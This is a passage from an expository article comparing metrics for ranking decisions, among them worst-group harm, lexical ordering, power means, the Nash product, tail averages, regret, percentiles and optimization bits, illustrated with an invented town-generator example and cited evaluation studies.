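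An evaluator who uses worst-group harm must also decide what counts as a group. In the town, (1,2,1) won because 300 residents could stay at home, which kept the estate's harm to 0.7. All 300 live in the estate's north block, and everyone in the south block has to leave. If the evaluator treats the two blocks as separate groups, the south block's harm is 1, and all 15 options have a worst-group harm of 1. With smaller groups, the evaluator can see harms that an average hides, but more options tie. Leximin can break those ties, though its ranking also depends on the groups.

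### Lexical ordering

Unlike leximin, which gives priority to people, lexical ordering gives priority to kinds of harm. The evaluator lists the kinds of harm from most to least important and compares two options on the first kind where they differ. The option with less of that harm is better. If the hospital and the industrial park swapped their rescaled harms, the option's leximin rank would stay the same, because it depends only on how bad the harms are, but a lexical ordering that started with deaths could rank the option very differently.

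The ordering doesn't determine how to combine harms of the same kind. If two hospitals lost power, an evaluator would still have to choose between minimizing total deaths and minimizing deaths at the hospital with the most.

Lexical ordering appeals morally to people who think some things should not be for sale. Rawls, for example, put basic liberties ahead of economic advantages. In the version of the town where industry stood to lose only $50, the decision with the least summed harm allowed two deaths to save industry $40. A lexical ordering that puts deaths first rules out this mistake and needs no exchange rate between lives and money.

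On a short list, a weighted sum can produce the same ranking as a lexical ordering. For the town's 15 options, an evaluator could count 2,000 points for each death, one for each evacuation and one for each $1 million lost. The rankings match because deaths are counted in whole numbers and the other harms together never exceed 1,050 points.

A weighted sum can no longer imitate a lexical ordering once deaths can differ by small fractions, as expected deaths do. An option with 0.0001 fewer expected deaths gains only 0.2 points, so a single extra evacuation outweighs it. A larger weight would fix that case but fail for an even smaller difference in deaths. No numerical score of any kind can reproduce a lexical ordering of two continuous harms, because each level of the first harm would need its own interval of scores, and there are more levels than non-overlapping intervals on the number line.

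The lack of trade-offs is also the main objection to lexical metrics. When outcomes are uncertain, reducing expected deaths from 2 to 1.999999 would justify evacuating the whole estate. Almost every decision changes somebody's chance of dying at least slightly, so two options almost never tie on expected deaths. A ranking meant to depend on deaths, evacuations and money would in practice depend only on deaths.

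### Morality Chains

Morality Chains, a recent formalism, looks lexical but is not strictly so. *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh et al., 2026) uses it to evaluate AI agents on 98 problems modeled on the trolley dilemma. In one problem, a trolley will kill five people if the agent does nothing. The agent can switch the trolley to a track where it will kill three people, or save the five by pushing one bystander in front of it.

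A chain lists moral norms from most to least important. The agent gets a score between 0 and 1 on each norm, and the overall score is a weighted average. The least important norm has a weight of 1, and the weight of each norm above it is

(total weight of all the less important norms + 1) / β,

where β is the smallest difference in a norm's score that the designers consider significant. With β at 0.01, two norms have weights of 200 and 1, and a third norm at the top would have a weight of 20,200.

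Suppose avoiding personal harm, such as pushing someone, ranks above minimizing deaths. Doing nothing scores 1 on personal harm and 0 on deaths, for an overall score of 200/201, or 0.995. Switching tracks scores 0.997, and pushing the bystander scores 0.004. A lexical rule would give the same ranking, though two extra deaths change the score by only 0.002.

Another possible action saves everyone but has a 0.1% chance of causing a fatal push. It would score 0.999 on personal harm and almost 1 on deaths. Its weighted total would be about 200.8 before dividing by 201, compared with 200.4 for switching tracks. Morality Chains would therefore rank it above switching tracks, whereas a strict lexical rule would rank switching tracks higher, letting three people die to avoid the 0.1% risk.

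This departure from strict priority seems sensible, but the usual test might not detect the risk. By default, Rosen and colleagues estimate the scores from 100 runs. An agent with a 0.1% chance of a fatal push in each run would finish all 100 without one about 90% of the time, and it would then get a perfect score on personal harm.

### Softening lexical priority with thresholds

A threshold makes the priority apply only until a harm is low enough. *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses this idea to train a system with several ranked goals. It replaces the system's score Q on each goal with min(τ, Q), where τ is the lowest acceptable score. Options that score τ or higher on a goal therefore tie, and the system chooses between them by their scores on the next goal.

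Suppose up to two deaths and 900 evacuations count as acceptable in the town. Six options keep deaths to two or fewer, and three of those keep evacuations to 900 or fewer. Of those three, (2,1,1) costs industry the least, so it ranks first. Without thresholds, (4,0,0) ranked first under lexical ordering.

But even with thresholds, harms above the acceptable level take absolute priority. Reducing expected deaths from 2.01 to 2 would still justify any number of evacuations, while reducing them from 2 to 0 would not count unless the evaluator added a later step to break ties.

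Philosophers apply a similar rule to people instead of kinds of harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of prioritarianism in which anyone whose basic needs are unmet has absolute priority over anyone whose needs are met. Among people on the same side of that line, the worse off get extra weight but not absolute priority. This would allow the pill to cure the others in Darsh's group if everyone, including Darsh, were on the same side, but Darsh would still get the pill if only Darsh were below the line.

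Ignoring small differences instead of setting a threshold can produce cycles. This can happen, for example, if the evaluator treats options whose deaths differ by one or less as tied, and then compares those options by evacuations.

| Option | Deaths | Evacuations |
|---|---|---|
| (4,0,0) | 0 | 1,000 |
| (3,1,0) | 1 | 900 |
| (2,2,0) | 2 | 700 |

Under this rule, (3,1,0) beats (4,0,0) and (2,2,0) beats (3,1,0), in each case because the winner has fewer evacuations. But (4,0,0) beats (2,2,0) because they differ by two deaths. A fixed threshold avoids this cycle because it assigns each option a score before comparing it with any other.

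Thresholds also cause technical problems in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards over a series of actions. Tercan and Prabhu (2024) explain in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* that the Bellman equation, which usually lets a system calculate an action's value from the value of what follows, does not apply to these problems. Earlier methods were therefore rules of thumb without guarantees, and some could fail to reach the goal. An evaluator who has already calculated the harms of complete plans does not face this difficulty.

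### Power means and the Nash product

The sum and the worst case are the two ends of a family of metrics called power means:

Mₚ = ((h₁ᵖ + h₂ᵖ + … + hₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

At p = 1, the power mean of the harms is their ordinary average, which ranks options in the same order as the sum. As p rises, the largest harms count for more, and as p approaches infinity, the power mean approaches the largest harm.

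| Option | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = 5 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2,0,2) | **0.47** | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1 |
| (1,2,1) | 0.50 | **0.52** | **0.57** | **0.7** |
| (2,1,1) | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.9 |
| (4,0,0) | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 1 |

The winner in the town changes from (2,0,2) to (1,2,1) when p reaches about 1.27. So an evaluator who gives large harms only slightly more weight than the plain sum does will get the same winner as with the worst-group metric.

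Cousins derives this family from axioms. The score must rise when harm rises, treat groups alike, change smoothly and ignore groups that the decision doesn't affect, and its ranking must not depend on the common unit of harm. To fix the scale, doubling every harm must double the score, and a harm of 1 for everyone must give a score of 1. Only power means satisfy all these conditions. The axioms exclude leximin and lexical ordering because they can reverse a ranking after an arbitrarily small change in harm.

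If fairness means that making harms more equal without changing their average must never count as worse, then p must also be at least 1. With p below 1, an evaluator can score better by concentrating harm. At p = 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean, which is zero whenever any one harm is zero. Because industry loses nothing under (0,0,4), that option would get a perfect score even though ten people die and the whole estate has to leave.

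Multiplying makes more sense for benefits. The Nash product multiplies everyone's well-being and selects the option with the largest result. Endriss gives an example in which two people get either 4 each or 2 and 6. The sums are equal, but the products are 16 and 12, so the Nash product ranks the equal split higher.

Multiplying the benefits also requires no exchange rate between them. In the town, an evaluator can multiply the lives saved, the residents kept at home and the millions of dollars saved, all compared with sending no generators. For (1,2,1) this gives 6 × 300 × 30 = 54,000. Both (2,1,1) and (1,1,2) score 24,000, and every other option scores zero because it leaves somebody with nothing. Measuring the money in cents would multiply every score by the same amount and leave the ranking unchanged.

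*Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026) finds the same advantage in multiplying payoffs instead of adding them when it measures how much a group loses because its members act selfishly. Rescaling one player's payoffs changes the result only if the payoffs are added.

The Nash product depends on what counts as zero. If the evaluator removes the five options that give the hospital nothing and measures lives saved relative to the worst remaining option, which has four deaths, then (1,2,1) saves no lives and scores zero. Only (2,1,1) scores above zero.

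The product is also unstable near zero. The estate gets no benefit under (2,0,2), so the geometric mean of the three parties' rescaled well-being is 0. If the data wrongly showed that ten residents could stay at home, the geometric mean would jump to 0.19. By contrast, Cousins proves that a power mean of harms with p of at least 1 is never wrong by more than the largest error in any group's harm.

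Minimizing harm and maximizing well-being can favor different options. Suppose one option causes a harm of 1 to one party and none to another, while a second causes a harm of 0.9 to both. A power mean of harms with p = 2 is lower for the first option, which makes it the better choice by that measure. But if well-being is 1 minus harm, the Nash product is higher for the second, since 0.1 × 0.1 is more than 1 × 0. Cousins notes that the two approaches always agree only at the ends of the power-mean family, the sum and the worst case.

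Researchers now use this family of metrics for AI as well as for elections. *Optimal Voting* (2026) uses it to study which voting rules do best under different ideas of social welfare. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) applies the sum, the Nash product and the worst case to training AI systems on feedback from people who disagree. In its example, half the population values three answers at 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other half values them at 0, 0.5 and 1. All three answers average 0.5, so training on everyone's feedback together does not favor the second answer, which is the compromise. The Nash product and the worst case both select it, but only if the developers recorded which group each piece of feedback came from.

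### Priorities that change in a crisis

All these metrics give the worst off the same kind of priority whether overall welfare is high or low. Hospitals, by contrast, often treat the sickest patients first in normal times, but in a disaster they may treat those most likely to survive. Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026), in *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, turn this practice into a metric that is closer to the sum when overall welfare is low and closer to the worst case when it is high.

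A simple switch between the two rules can contradict itself. Suppose two patients need the only ventilator, which doubles a patient's chance of survival. It would raise the weaker patient's chance from 0.1 to 0.2 and the stronger patient's from 0.5 to 1. The hospital measures welfare by the average chance of survival in a crisis and by the worst-off patient's chance otherwise. It defines a crisis as welfare below 0.4. If it assumes a crisis, it treats the stronger patient, and the average is 0.55, so there is no crisis. If it assumes no crisis, it treats the weaker patient, and the worst-off patient's chance is 0.2, so there is a crisis.

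Echenique and colleagues avoid this by requiring the level of welfare that sets the priorities to equal the level that those priorities produce. In the simplest version, an option's welfare v satisfies

v = (1 − v) × average + v × lowest,

which gives v = average / (1 + average − lowest). When v is small, nearly all the weight is on the average. As v rises, more of it moves to the worst-off person.

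With the same survival chances, 100 patients and 50 ventilators, the option that scores higher on the metric depends on the size of the weaker group. If ten patients are in that group, treating them first results in 67 expected survivors, and treating the stronger patients first results in 71. Treating the weaker patients first still scores higher, by 0.456 to 0.441. If 30 patients are in the weaker group, treating them first results in 12 fewer expected survivors instead of four fewer, and treating the stronger patients first scores higher, by 0.412 to 0.389. The ranking switches when the weaker group has about 19 patients.

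The result is similar for the town if well-being is 1 minus harm. Initially, (1,2,1) scores best on the metric, but if the generators prevented only a fifth as much harm, (2,0,2) would narrowly score best.

It is not obvious that priorities should move in this direction. Echenique and colleagues also describe the opposite rule, under which the worst off matter more when welfare is low. They suggest it might suit vaccination, where the most vulnerable come first while immunity is low and efficiency matters more later. They cite governments that moved education spending towards vulnerable students during crises. Both rules are mathematically consistent, so the evaluator has to argue for one of them. The method also assumes that well-being is comparable between people, which is easier to accept for survival chances than for a mixture of deaths, evacuations and money.

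### Tail averages

A tail average, the mean of the worst few percent of results, is another compromise between the sum and the worst case. In finance it is called conditional value at risk, or CVaR.

*SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) used it to compare 11 language models on 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three other language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) judged each answer for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable information. The formula for combining their scores gives a result closer to the most severe score than an average would. If two judges give a harm of 0 and the third gives 1, the combined harm is 0.78, while the average is 0.33.

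Each answer has four harm values h between 0 and 1, and its total risk is the sum of −log(1 − h) over the four. This makes severe harms count for much more, since a harm of 0.5 adds 0.69 and a harm of 0.99 adds 4.6. A model's main score is its average risk on the worst 5% of prompts (about 45).

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest score, 1.69, and a 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 had the highest, 8.40. Ranking the models by their average over all prompts would have changed the order of only one pair. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also one of the judges, which may have lowered its score, and a model can reduce its measured risk by refusing to answer. Abhishek and colleagues acknowledge both limits and advise sorting models into tiers, because some neighboring models' scores are too close to separate.

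The tail in SHARP consists of prompts, not people. A good score therefore means that a model's worst answers are relatively mild, but it doesn't show that the model treats the worst-off group well, because those mild failures could all affect the same minority.

An evaluator could apply the same calculation to people. In a town of 2,000, the average harm to the worst-off 5% would cover 100 residents, whichever neighborhoods they lived in, so the evaluator wouldn't need to define groups first. The evaluator would still have to choose the percentage, and the average would leave out everyone else. A plan that caused a harm of 1 to each of 100 people and none to the rest would tie with a plan that caused the same harm to those 100 and a harm of 0.9 to each of the other 1,900.

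## Percentile, regret and other measures of position

A summed harm of 1.5 means little without the other options' scores. An evaluator can express the comparison as a rank, a percentile, a regret or a number of bits. The same choice can score very differently on these measures, even when nobody disputes the harm table or the metric.

### Rank and percentile

Suppose that B of the other options score better than the chosen one, T tie with it and W score worse. With N options in the set,

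rank = 1 + B + T/2

percentile = 100 × (W + T/2) / (N − 1).

On summed harm in the town, (2,1,1) has one option ahead of it and four tied with it, so its rank is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. Its percentile, as before, is 79.

When a tie counts as half a win, the percentiles of all the options average 50, because each pair contributes one point in total whether one option wins or the two tie. A system that chose at random would therefore average 50, however many options tied. If ties counted as full wins, the same system would score 100 whenever all the options were equally bad.

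### Regret

regret = chosen option's score − lowest score in the set

Regret is measured in the units of the metric, so the metric must produce numbers. Leximin and lexical ordering produce only an order, so they can give an option's rank but not its regret. Under a lexical ordering, an evaluator can still list how an option differs from the best one. Compared with (4,0,0), for example, (2,1,1) results in two more deaths, 100 fewer evacuations and $30 million less in losses.

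Database researchers use regret to choose a few items, such as hotels, to show someone who hasn't stated their preferences. They often divide regret by the best score, as *Getting more from the skyline operator through restricted skylines, regret minimizing sets* (2022) explains. If the best hotel scores 80 and the best one shown scores 72, the regret is 8 and the regret ratio is 10%. *Skyline Operators and Regret Minimization Techniques for Managing User Preferences* (2022) notes that adding unimportant items to the database doesn't change the result.

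The ratio works less well for harms. It is undefined if the best option does no harm, and it shrinks when the table includes harm that nobody can prevent. The summed harm of (2,1,1) is 7% above the best option's, but the gap falls to 4% if the table includes a village that suffers a harm of 1 whatever the town does.

The same researchers have a more useful idea for evaluators who can't settle on a metric, which is to report the largest regret under any scoring rule a user might plausibly have. In the town, the plausible rules might be all the power means from the plain average to the worst case. Under any of these rules, (1,2,1) is at most 0.03 worse than the best option, while (2,0,2) can be almost 0.3 worse.

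To compare cases with different amounts at stake, an evaluator can place the choice between a random one and the best one:

scaled score = (average score − chosen score) / (average score − best score).

The average covers all the options, so it is the expected score of a random choice. The best option gets a scaled score of 1, a random choice averages 0, and any option worse than average gets a negative score. The 15 options in the town have an average summed harm of 1.75, so (2,1,1) has a scaled score of 0.72 and (4,0,0) has −0.70. Adding the same harm to every option doesn't change the scaled scores, but adding bad options to the list raises them, as it does with percentiles.

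### When rank and regret disagree

Suppose an AI system chooses among 11 plans for restoring power, and each plan is scored by the total hours that homes go without power, in thousands. Here are two possible lists of scores.

| | List A | List B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 10, 60, 61, 62, … 69 | 10.0, 10.1, 10.2, … 10.9, 60 |
| Chosen plan | 60 | 10.9 |
| Percentile | 90 | 10 |
| Regret | 50 | 0.9 |
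| Scaled score | −0.01 | 0.82 |

In list A, the system's chosen plan beats nine of the ten others but is worse than the only good one. It does very slightly worse than a random choice on average, because a random choice sometimes finds the good plan. In list B, nine plans beat the chosen one, but the difference is so small that an error in the simulator could account for it.

Percentiles mislead when scores are bunched together or one option is far ahead of the rest, and regret misleads when the score has no clear meaning. A regret of 50,000 hours is easy to understand, but a regret of 0.1 on a sum of rescaled harms is not. Regret also depends heavily on a single option, the best one. If the best plan in list A exists only because of a mistake in the simulator, the true regret is zero, but correcting the mistake would barely change the percentile.

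*RRR* (Jagadish, 2018) argues for ranks because people understand what it means to be in the top ten but may not understand a score's absolute value. A small range of scores can also contain a large part of a dataset. *RRR* therefore looks for a small set of items that includes at least one of the top k under every possible ranking rule. That suits someone choosing a hotel, but when the scores measure deaths or hours without power, it seems better to report both the percentile and the regret.

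### Bits of optimization power

Percentiles hardly distinguish between the best options on a long list. Out of a million options, the 10th best and the 1,000th best both have a percentile of at least 99.9. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, proposed a measure in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) that separates them:

bits = −log₂(options at least as good as the chosen one / all options).

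Out of a million options, the 10th best gets 16.6 bits and the 1,000th best gets 10. Each additional bit halves the share of options that do at least as well. In the town example, (2,0,2) has the lowest summed harm of 15 options, so it gets log₂(15), or 3.9 bits. Six options, including (2,1,1) itself, do at least as well as (2,1,1), so it gets log₂(15/6), or 1.3 bits. If the evaluator has only a random sample of 1,000 options, the measure can't go much above 10 bits.

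Yudkowsky meant this as a measure of how strongly any process, such as a person or natural selection, steers the world towards what it prefers, so the ordering should reflect the process's own preferences. An evaluator who uses a different one may mistake different priorities for a lack of skill. For example, giving all four generators to the hospital scores 3.9 bits on a lexical ordering that puts deaths first, but 0 bits on an ordering by summed harm.

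*How to measure optimisation power* objects that bits measure how hard a solution is to find rather than how good it is. A solution could take ten thousand more bits to find than a human's and be only slightly better. One commenter attributes this to the problem itself. If half of all solutions score at least 0.99 out of 1, a single bit is enough to get one of them, and another hundred bits can add at most 0.01 to the score. That seems right, but it means an evaluator still needs the scores to know whether the extra bits mattered.

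Bits do not fully measure even the difficulty of a problem. Another commenter compares subtraction with finding values that make a long logical formula true. A random guess could be equally unlikely to succeed at either, so solving either would earn the same number of bits, although subtraction is trivial and the logic problem may be practically impossible.

Altair (2012), in *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power*, points out that the measure needs a baseline, which is what would have happened without the system. A commenter suggested setting the baseline by replacing the system's output with random noise. Altair replied that noise can be far worse than doing nothing, since a car with random controls would crash and a parked car would not. A random choice from the option set can be just as weak a baseline.

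*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (mattmacdermott, 2023) avoids this by replacing the count of options with probabilities. The measure becomes −log₂ of the chance that the default would have done at least as well. If the default sends each generator to a random site, giving all four to the hospital scores 6.3 bits on the lexical ordering, because only one of the 81 possible assignments does so. If the default is the town's usual practice, and that would give all four to the hospital 90% of the time, the same choice scores 0.15 bits.

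The same post tries to account for how much better some outcomes are than others. Its measure is based on the share of the default's expected utility, with the worst outcome set to zero, that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. If three outcomes with utilities of 0, 5 and 10 are equally likely, the best one accounts for 10/15 of the total, so achieving it is worth log₂(15/10), or about 0.58 bits.

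Adding an outcome with a utility of −1,000 and no chance of happening lowers the best outcome's share to 1,010/3,015, so achieving it is worth 1.58 bits. The post rejects the formula because it is so sensitive to the worst outcome. It also mistakenly states that a terrible outcome can make the score arbitrarily low. As the added outcome gets worse, the score approaches the value Yudkowsky's version would have given, here log₂ 3.

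A follow-up, *Optimisation Measures: Desiderata, Impossibility, Proposals*, sets out six conditions for a good measure. It should change smoothly, not depend on the unit or the zero point of utility, equal zero when expected utility hasn't changed, rise whenever expected utility rises, and treat a gamble as the average of its outcomes. The post proves that any measure satisfying all six is the gain in expected utility over the default, on some scale. The scaled score above is one such measure.

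Bits fail several of the conditions. Suppose three equally likely outcomes have utilities of 0, 3 and 4. Getting 3 for certain scores 0.58 bits. A coin toss between 0 and 4 averages 0.79 bits, although its expected utility is only 2.

Scott Garrabrant suggested dropping the condition about gambles and measuring the smallest change to the default probabilities that would produce a result at least as good, so wasted effort does not raise the score. The coin toss scores zero because its expected utility is below the default's 2.33.

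### Ranking policies by volume

Policies can't be counted when they can mix actions in any proportion, because there are infinitely many of them. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) measures the volume of sets of policies instead. It seeks one policy for an AI system that serves many people with different goals. Adding up everyone's rewards would again raise the problem of interpersonal comparison. Voting rules avoid this because they need only each person's ranking of the policies, but even a small problem with 243 situations and six actions has about 10¹⁸⁹ policies to rank, not counting mixtures.

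Alamdari and colleagues describe each policy by how often it leads to each combination of situation and action. Treated as coordinates, these frequencies make each policy a point, and together the policies fill a solid shape. A person's average reward is a weighted sum of the coordinates, so a flat cut through the shape separates the policies the person likes less than a given one from the rest. The given policy's rank for that person is the share of the shape's volume on the less-liked side, which is also the chance that it beats a policy drawn at random from the shape.

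For example, suppose a grid operator has to cut off one of three districts each day. A policy sets the share of days each district is cut off, and the possible policies form a triangle. Each district wants its share as low as possible. Under equal shares, each district's rank is 4/9, or 44%, because its share is above a third in 4/9 of the triangle. No policy gives all three districts a higher rank. If one district claimed that its blackouts were ten times as bad as before, its ranks would stay the same.

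Once each person has a rank for every policy, we can apply voting rules to the ranks. The Borda rule picks the policy with the highest total rank. Approval voting counts the people for whom a policy ranks above some level, such as 90%. Alamdari and colleagues also study a rule they call max-quantile, which picks the policy whose lowest rank from any person is highest. They prove that there is always a policy that everyone ranks at 1/e (about 37%) or higher, however many people there are.

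A related measure for allocating goods that can't be split is the share of random allocations that a person would like less than the one they got. *Thinned Quantile Shares are Universally Feasible* (2026) notes that this share also depends only on each person's order of preference, and that random sampling can estimate it.

To test the rules, Alamdari and colleagues simulated five warehouses, each of which could be normal, risky or in the middle of an incident. An inspector could visit at most one warehouse at a time. Each person cared about particular warehouses and penalized incidents there on a different scale. The researchers drew 500,000 random policies to estimate the ranks, then averaged the results over ten versions of the problem. They measured inequality with the Gini index, where 0 means everyone does equally well. They measured overall success with the geometric mean of people's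 results on a 0-to-1 scale.

| Rule | Gini index, 5 people | Geometric mean, 5 people | Gini index, 10 people | Geometric mean, 10 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest sum of rewards | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Worst-off person first | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Borda | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Max-quantile | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

The rule that maximized the sum almost ignored one person. But the comparison put both this rule and the worst-off rule at a disadvantage, because they used the raw rewards, which the researchers had deliberately put on unequal scales. The experiment did not test a sum of range-scaled rewards, which might have done much better.

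Volume also depends on how the evaluator describes the actions. If the grid operator has two switches that each cut off district A, there are four actions instead of three. A policy that cuts off each district a third of the time now ranks at 74% for A and 30% for each of the others, although it causes the same blackouts as before.

Some of the rules are hard to compute. Finding the policy that is the favorite of the most people is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large problem, and even getting close is hard. Finding the exact winner of approval voting is also NP-hard when the required rank is above 7/8. Nobody has settled how hard the Borda rule is to compute. Still, every rule took less than ten minutes on the warehouse problem, after up to two hours of sampling with 20 parallel processes. Alamdari and colleagues expect to need better algorithms to go beyond thousands of people,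 situations and actions.

### Measuring regret against a reference plan

*TRIAGE* (Al Nazi and Roy Dipta, 2026) uses both regret and a scaled score to test whether language models can plan their own work. A model receives about 30 problems and a budget of tokens, the small pieces of text it generates. It must decide in advance which problems to attempt, in what order, and how many tokens to use on each. In the main test, the budget was half the number of tokens the model had used to attempt all the problems in an earlier run.

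The earlier run also showed which problems the model could solve and what each one cost. From this, the researchers worked out the largest number of problems that any plan could have solved within the budget, which they call the oracle value. They also averaged the results of 1,000 random orders. If a random order solves six problems, the oracle solves ten and the model's plan solves seven, then

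efficiency = (7 − 6) / (10 − 6) = 0.25

normalized regret = (10 − 7) / 10 = 0.30.

Across 20 models in 30 configurations, efficiency averaged 0.10 and regret averaged 0.50, so the models did only slightly better than a random order and missed half of what they could have achieved. These figures don't account for the number of tokens the model assigned to each problem. When the researchers enforced those numbers, efficiency fell to −0.60 and regret rose to 0.88, mainly because the models had assigned too few tokens. The researchers assumed that a model would fail whenever it assigned fewer tokens than it had used in the earlier run, though a model told its limit might have written a shorter solution.

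The problems come from mathematics competitions, science exams, coding tests and similar sources, and all have correct answers. The only value judgment needed to find the oracle value is to count every problem equally. In a value-laden decision, a regret of zero means only that the system did as well as possible by the chosen metric.

Efficiency becomes unstable when a random order does almost as well as the oracle. If a random order solves 9.9 problems on average and the oracle solves ten, a plan that solves nine has an efficiency of −9. When the budget covers every problem, any complete order does as well as the oracle, so the formula divides by zero. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta therefore rely on regret for that test.

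### Averaging over cases and repeated runs

An average percentile gives every case equal weight, whatever is at stake. A system that makes the best choice in nine trivial cases and the worst choice in a deadly one averages 90. Average regret has the opposite weakness, because one very large case can hide how the system did in all the others. It also requires measuring harm on the same scale in every case, so the evaluator can't rescale the harms separately for each one.

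Scaled scores can also mislead when they are averaged across cases. Suppose that in one case the average harm is 10, the best choice does 9.9 and the system's choice does 10.9, for a score of −9. In another, the average harm is 100 and the system makes the best choice, which does no harm, for a score of 1. The mean score is −4, although the system has prevented nearly all the harm it could. Adding up the harms before dividing gives (110 − 10.9) / (110 − 9.9), or 0.99, but this works only if the harms are in the same units.

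*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* questions whether evaluators should average ranks. Suppose one system gets the best outcome half the time and the third best otherwise, while another gets the second best 99% of the time and the fourth best 1% of the time. The order of the outcomes isn't enough to determine which system did better. Comparing average ranks gives an answer, but it assumes that all the steps between places are equally large. Without that assumption, an evaluator can use only figures such as the median and the worst rank. The worst few results are worth reporting even alongside an average, because the average could hide them.

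Bits are easier to combine. If a random choice has a 1/8 chance of doing at least as well as the AI in one case and a 1/4 chance in another, the chance of doing so in both is 1/32, so the 3 bits and 2 bits add up to 5. The total grows with the number of cases, so comparing tests of different lengths requires an average per case.

Language models often give different answers to the same question, so an evaluator should run each case several times. Averaging the runs within each case before averaging across cases prevents cases with more runs from counting for more. If each of 100 cases is run ten times, the margin of error should be based on a sample size of 100, not 1,000. The evaluator should also report a measure of spread with the average, because a system that alternates between the best and worst options has the same average percentile as one that always picks the middle option.

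In TRIAGE, Al Nazi and Roy Dipta asked models for up to three plans per task. The correlation between the model rankings from different runs was 0.80 when they enforced the token allocations and 0.58 when they didn't, on a scale where 1 means an identical order. At 0.58, about one pair of models in five changes places from one run to the next. The earlier run that set the standard for regret also varied. When the researchers repeated it, the models were consistently right or consistently wrong on 83% of the problems and gave mixed results on the rest, so part of the measured regret may come from luck in that run.

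Averaging a system's percentiles also gives a very different number from ranking its policy as a whole. Suppose a system's choices are at the 60th percentile in each of 100 cases, all with long lists of options. Its average is 60, which random choices would reach less than once in 3,000 attempts. The system's 100 decisions taken together therefore have a higher average percentile than more than 99.9% of all possible combinations.

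## How the choice of metric changes the ranking in published studies

The town with four generators is invented, but several studies have scored real or simulated alternatives under more than one metric. Changing the metric hardly affected which alternative won in some studies, but produced a different winner in others.

### Studies in which the metrics mostly agreed

Governments and charities often have more applicants for help than places. They can give the places to the people they expect to do worst without help (risk-based targeting) or to the people they expect to gain the most from it (effect-based targeting). Risk-based targeting sounds fairer, so it might seem certain to rank higher under a metric that gives extra weight to people who are badly off.

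Sharma and Wilder (2025), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, tested this with data from five randomized trials, which covered grants to very poor families in India, job training, smaller school classes in Tennessee, acupuncture for headaches, and a licorice solution for sore throats after surgery. Sharma and Wilder scored both kinds of targeting by total benefit, by a sum that gives more weight to people at higher risk, and by the Nash product.

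Estimates of who benefits are often biased in practice, so Sharma and Wilder also biased theirs deliberately. They removed up to 40% of the data, dropping the treated people who seemed to benefit most and the untreated people who seemed to have the least to gain.

In simulations with accurate estimates, effect-based targeting produced the larger total benefit in all five trials. Using the Nash product changed the winner only for the Indian grants when the bias was severe. Using the weighted sum usually changed it only when the weights were steep. The table shows the weight that a person at the 75th percentile of risk must have, relative to a person at the 25th, before risk-based targeting wins.

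| Trial | 10% of data removed | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grants in India | 70 | 9.5 | 2.7 | 1 |
| Job training | 26 | 9.5 | 5.8 | 1.6 |
| Sore throat | 55 | 26 | 16 | 7.4 |
| Acupuncture | 43 | 29 | 6.5 | 18 |
| Class size | over 100 | over 100 | over 100 | over 100 |

For the Indian grants, risk-based targeting had caught up on the plain total by the time 40% of the data were missing. The Nash product therefore seems to have changed which method ranked first only where the methods were already close.

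One likely reason for the agreement is that people at higher risk tended to gain slightly more from help in four of the five trials, although the estimates were too imprecise to be sure. If they did gain more, a program that picks the people who gain most would also reach many of those who are worst off.

Sharma and Wilder produced the accurate estimates artificially, by giving the model part of each person's outcome in advance. When the model had only the information that a real program would have, effect-based targeting was clearly better only in the class-size trial. In the trials on Indian grants and sore throats, risk-based targeting did at least as well on the plain total whenever they biased the data. The quality of the predictions therefore mattered more than the choice of metric.

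Climate policy is another case of agreement, though only for part of the century. Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, built 100 models of the climate and the economy by combining published assumptions about growth, warming, the cost of cutting emissions and the damage from heat. For each model, they found the path of emissions cuts that would be best if that model were right. They then tested all 100 paths in all 100 models and measured each path's regret relative to the best path for that model.

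The path with the smallest maximum regret and the path with the smallest mean regret are nearly identical until 2050, when both bring net emissions to zero. After that, the first soon starts removing more carbon dioxide than the economy emits, while the second does so only several decades later. About 80% of all the paths reach zero only after 2050, so the two paths don't match up to that year just because all the paths are alike.

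This is probably because the regrets are lopsided. Emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much causes four times as much regret on average as emitting the same amount too little, and 15 times as much in the worst case. A few disastrous futures therefore strongly affect the mean as well as setting the maximum.

Rennels and colleagues also calculated the path that maximizes average welfare across the 100 models, and it reaches zero nearly 30 years later. They attribute the more cautious policy to a concern with regret. But that concern can't explain why the path with the highest average welfare differs from the one with the smallest mean regret, because average welfare and mean regret rank any fixed list of paths identically.

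Suppose the best possible welfare is 10 in one future and 20 in another. A path that achieves 8 and 15 has regrets of 2 and 5, so its mean regret is 3.5. This is the average of the best results (15) minus the path's average welfare (11.5). The average of the best results is the same for every path, so the path with the lowest mean regret always has the highest average welfare.

The difference between the mean-regret path and the average-welfare path must come from the list of alternatives. Rennels and colleagues chose the mean-regret path from 100 candidates, each of which is the best path for one particular model. They optimized the average-welfare path separately, so it didn't have to be the best path for any one model. The comparison between maximum and mean regret is cleaner, because they used both metrics to rank the same 100 paths.

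### Studies in which the winner changed

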